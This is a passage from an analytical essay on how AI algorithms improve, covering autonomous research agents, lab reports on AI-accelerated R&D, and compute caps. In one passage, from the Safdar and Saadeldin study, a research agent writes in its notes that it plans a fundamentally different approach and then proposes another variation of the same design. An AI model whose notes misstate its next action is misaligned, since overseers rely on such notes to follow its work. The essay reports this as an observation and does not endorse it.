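These results don't show that either company has found a new principle. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI ran as many as 10,000 agents at once and spent millions of dollars on computing, so scale may explain part of the success. Scale explains less of the many further results from an internal model that OpenAI released on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, because each took, on average, about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro's computation. The model itself must have been much better at mathematics, but the improvement could have come from more training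 compute, more practice problems or a new method, and OpenAI hasn't published enough to tell which.

A laboratory may not know how large its own advance is. The Pioneer quoted the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying of the Millennium Prize problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Anthropic's result a few weeks earlier suggests that OpenAI was not the only company with an unusually strong unreleased model, which makes a single insight that only OpenAI had less likely.

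### A lead of months or a new principle?

The table shows how long laboratories kept several advances internal.

| Advance | Earliest known date | Release | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | At least 7 months |
| Reasoning training | November 2023 | September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Early 2024 | June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
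| OpenAI's mathematics model | Late August 2026 | Still internal on 6 October 2026 | More than 5 weeks |

The date for GPT-4 is when OpenAI began recruiting outside testers, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The range for Sonnet is wide because Anthropic released two versions and Amodei said only that it was trained 9 to 12 months before his essay.

Comparisons between released models leave out the time a model spends inside a laboratory before release. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In cyber capabilities the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If laboratories keep closed models for two to seven months before releasing them, open models are six to eleven months behind the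 most advanced internal ones in overall capability.

A secret tenfold gain in efficiency would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary lead of this kind, because at recent rates it equals about seven to eleven months of progress. Rivals can close an ordinary lead by continuing what they are already doing, but if the leader had a new principle, rivals with just as much compute would keep falling short until they discovered it or somebody leaked it. Outsiders might detect such a principle if a company got leading results with far fewer chips than its competitors, or if its advantage kept growing as everyone's training runs grew. None of the cases here clearly shows either pattern. Reasoning training comes closest to a new principle, and DeepSeek matched o1 within months of its release.

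That precedent may not hold for the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects. Reasoning training spread quickly because several companies already had strong pretrained models to use it on, and because OpenAI sold access to a product that showed it worked. A small team with a brain-like algorithm would have fewer people who could leak it and would not need to release anything. Rivals' experience with language models might not help them much in reproducing it.

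## What kind of advance would AI systems find if they did the research?

The next large insight may come from an AI system. Researchers have begun to let AI agents, systems that carry out long series of steps by themselves, handle the whole process of proposing changes to a model, testing them and deciding what to try next. If agents mostly find small changes, they will speed up progress that already looks smooth. If they can also find something as important as the transformer, a laboratory with the best agents might get it first.

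### An agent redesigns an image classifier

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, August 2026) describes ten weeks in which one agent worked alone on an image-recognition network. The agent ran about 150 training jobs, changing one thing at a time and keeping only the changes that raised accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first change the agent kept accounted for 21.41 of those 26.92 points, or about four fifths. The next largest source, a group of adjustments to the training settings, added 2.58 points, and no other source added as much as one point.

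The first change was hardly an insight, so this is not a clear case of one deep insight followed by many tweaks. The agent added a feedforward sublayer, a small network that processes each item separately after attention has combined information from all of them. The 2017 transformer already had one in every layer. The starting network lacked it, so the large gain mainly reflects a weak starting point.

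Percentage points also exaggerate the first change, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and the last few points are the hardest to gain. The error rate fell from 30.3% to 8.9% with the first change and to 3.4% by the end. On a log scale, the first change accounts for 56% of the total fall. The final network also had more than three times as many parameters as the first, so some of the improvement came from its larger size.

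After 13 experiments, the agent made little further progress, with only six of its next 29 changes helping, by an average of 0.17 points. Safdar and Saadeldin then gave it access to published research and explicitly allowed it to change the code. The share of its proposals that changed code, and not only settings, rose from 5% to 76%, but its successful changes still helped by an average of only 0.19 points.

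Safdar and Saadeldin blame most of this caution on the rule that the agent must discard any change that doesn't help immediately. Under that rule, it can't reach a design that starts out worse but ends up better, which is how a search gets stuck on Cunningham's rugged landscape. Some of the caution seems to have come from the agent itself. After a bold idea failed, it made safe proposals for several turns, even when it was free to try another bold one. Late in the project, it wrote in its notes that it planned a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation on the same design.

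The agent adapted its successful ideas from published work. But this was one run of one agent, and no human researcher worked on the same problem for comparison. A person under the same rule might have done no better.

### Agents that tune language models

Experiments on language models have mostly produced collections of small improvements. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of agents tried to improve a small model that trained for five minutes at a time. They accepted seven changes in 93 experiments, including different starting values for some parameters and a different learning rate at the end of training. One of the seven appears to have been only a repeat measurement of the original model to account for random variation. A single agent found no changes worth accepting in 100 experiments.

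*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) set agents nine goals, such as using the fewest parameters or the least memory, while keeping the model's predictions about as good as before. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra and had 100 experiments for each goal, each with up to ten minutes of training. With Opus 5, the best system cut the computation per training token by 4.6×. A conventional program that could only adjust a fixed list of numerical settings cut it by 2.4×, which is more than half of the agents' gain on a log scale. Neither figure is a compute-equivalent gain, because a model that uses less computation per token can train on more tokens in ten minutes.

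The agents' 32 findings covered architecture, optimisers, memory and inference. Many resembled existing research. For example, agents saved parameters by reusing the same transformer layers several times and learning how much weight to give each pass, a method similar to one in a 2026 paper.

Chen and colleagues then let an agent combine the findings in a model that trained for an hour. Its training loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original model at equal compute. If the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to other text roughly applies here, the original model would need perhaps two to three times as much compute to reach the same loss. That would be a respectable gain from many modest ideas, but nobody knows whether it would hold in a large training run.

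Agents can also do post-training research. In *Athanor* (2026), agents ran the whole process for about $12,000 in chip time and model use. Once the practical obstacles were gone, the clearest remaining limit was that their ideas weren't varied enough.

Four of the first 77 records in the nanoGPT speedrun credit an AI agent alongside a human contributor, and none of the four involved a deep idea. In one, the agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which agents worked on the speedrun alone. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. But interviews with human contributors suggest that people kept finding speed-ups, at about $2,500 in labour for each 1%.

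No AI agent is publicly known to have invented an architecture that developers then adopted in the largest language models. Older automated searches, which combined parts from a list written by people, had some success. One produced the basic design of EfficientNet, which set a record in image recognition in 2019. Another found the activation function Swish in 2017, although other researchers had already proposed it. Swish is now part of SwiGLU, one of the small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Laboratories may have better examples that they haven't published.

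### Ideas that are hard to check

AI has found new ideas in mathematics, including those behind the Navier–Stokes proof, but a mathematician or a proof-checking program can verify a proof without a large experiment. It is much more expensive to test an architecture whose advantage appears only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with problems such as making models cheaper to run than with designing new architectures.

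Uneven help of this kind could cause a burst of progress that soon stalls. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Total compute falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training as a whole becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. Another hundredfold improvement to the same process would barely reduce the total, so further large gains would require AI to improve the other process too.

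In recent tests, AI models did better at coding and optimisation than at tasks that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

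Models' research judgement is improving on at least one measure, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which human researchers and models chose the next step in AI research. Claude models from 2025 beat the researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the better of several next steps is easier than thinking of a new direction, but it is part of the same skill.

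### What the laboratories report

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

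A month later, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu gave a different impression. He said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

The two statements could both be true. Several Gemini models came out between them, and the later ones may have benefited more from AI. AI could also contribute a great deal while overall progress stays steady, if progress would otherwise have slowed because new ideas are getting harder to find. But Kavukcuoglu's remark, unlike the October report, included no measurements.

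The evidence from Anthropic points to a larger effect. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises an outside assessment by METR, which estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3× to 3×) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's research work probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no strong diminishing returns. Agents working alone on the speedrun did soon run out of improvements, but Anthropic's agents work with its researchers and on many more problems.

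Outsiders can't check which advances the estimate reflects. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A doubled rate could come from thousands of quick tweaks or a few large steps.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much gains in AI capability must raise research effort for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises Epoch AI's capability index by about 0.065 points, and that efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. Progress would therefore keep accelerating only if those 0.065 points raised research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% for each full point.

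Cunningham and colleagues then looked at the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is too high. Even if the reports were accurate, the gain would be only 9% per point. But that figure is an average over more than a year, and recent points have probably been worth more than earlier ones. The calculation also predates METR's assessment.

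### Are better algorithms enough if compute stops growing?

The 15% threshold assumes that better algorithms can substitute for compute. In the simplest model of this kind,

capability = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If AI researchers double A, capability doubles, even if nobody builds another chip.

The appendix by Cunningham and colleagues contrasts this with the extreme case described earlier, in which algorithms pay off only up to the available compute:

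capability = min(A, T) × T

The table uses arbitrary units.

| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | Capability if A × T | Capability if min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the third row, AI researchers have made the algorithms ten times better, but in the second model this has no benefit until compute grows too. Without more compute, better algorithms also stop producing better AI researchers, however talented the agents are.

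Real algorithms fall between the two models. The transformer helped even at very small scale, so it would have been valuable even if training runs had never grown.

Cunningham and colleagues also argue that the second model could mislead because developers expected their training runs to grow, and so may have found algorithms that suit large runs. They had little reason to look for algorithms that needed compute they would never have, or for ways to get the most from a small fixed amount. If compute were fixed, AI researchers would have a strong reason to look for ways to get more from it, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

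The experiments by Chen and colleagues support this on a very small scale. Agents with different goals and limits found different kinds of improvement, so what researchers discover depends partly on what is scarce. The experiments don't show that improvements for small training runs are as large as those that growing compute has made possible.

Forethought points out that scale dependence can either lower or raise the progress we should expect from AI researchers with fixed compute. The case for lowering it rests on Forethought's estimate that, if compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 FLOP, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Without another change as large as the transformer, progress at fixed compute would be much slower still.

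The case for raising it is that the past may be a poor guide. Each level of compute may make a new set of improvements worthwhile, and the set available at 10^27 or 10^32 FLOP could be much richer than earlier ones.

By itself, the second argument mostly adds uncertainty, because the new set could just as well be worse. The argument is stronger if AI takes over research soon after a large increase in compute. Few people would have experimented at the new scale, so agents might find large improvements that nobody had been able to test before. If compute had been fixed for years, people would already have found more of these improvements.

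### How much compute did past innovations need?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, Barnett estimated the total compute used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). The table gives six examples.

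| Innovation | Compute for experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training across many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

In these examples, the size of an advance has little to do with how much compute it took to develop. The transformer's experiments took less than a third as much compute as those for RMSNorm, a minor tweak. The transformer's inventors used eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A quarter of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, mostly because they performed the same calculations more efficiently, so researchers only had to check that they ran well on real hardware.

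Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting each project to eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, as are restrictions on chip exports to rival countries.

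But some of the innovations counted here contributed far more than others. In the main reconstruction of past progress, the transformer contributed by far the most, and its inventors could have developed it under either cap. The Chinchilla correction contributed the second most, but Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed it with a training run larger than GPT-3's, far above a cap at GPT-2's level. A cap could therefore have blocked many innovations and still allowed the one that contributed most.

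The estimates leave out failed experiments, earlier research and later tests at larger scale, so the real amount of compute used was higher. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so they might have needed less than the estimates suggest. Barnett's catalogue does not cover post-training or secret methods.

Innovations are also becoming more expensive. Among those that needed significant compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computation a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, a typical innovation of this kind in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and roughly 1,000 H100s. A compute cap that would have been harmless to research in 2017 could then seriously hinder it, including research by AI agents that can propose thousands of ideas but lack the compute to test them.

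### Limits on training runs

Some proposals would cap the size of training runs to prevent dangerous AI. Forethought discusses one with a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, and conclude that governments would also have to restrict research on algorithms. Otherwise, after five years, a run at the cap could do what had taken 243 times as much compute five years earlier.

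If most gains depend on growing compute, the limit would last longer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from the Gundlach study that algorithms improve about 1.5× a year at small scale. At that rate, five years of research would yield only about a 7.6× gain, which weakens the case for policing research as well as training.

Relying on the lower number would be risky. The estimate covers only pretraining, and developers could still improve small models through reasoning training or by distilling existing larger models. Strict data filtering also seems to help most when compute is limited. A cap would encourage people and AI agents to look for these kinds of improvement, so progress under it could be faster than past progress at the same scale.

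Scale dependence causes the opposite problem for plans to slow algorithmic progress while letting compute grow. One such plan, AI 2040, which Forethought discusses, would raise the largest training runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. With more compute, researchers can more easily notice an idea whose advantage grows with scale. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by 100× in a large run, and an agent with little research judgement would almost certainly notice.
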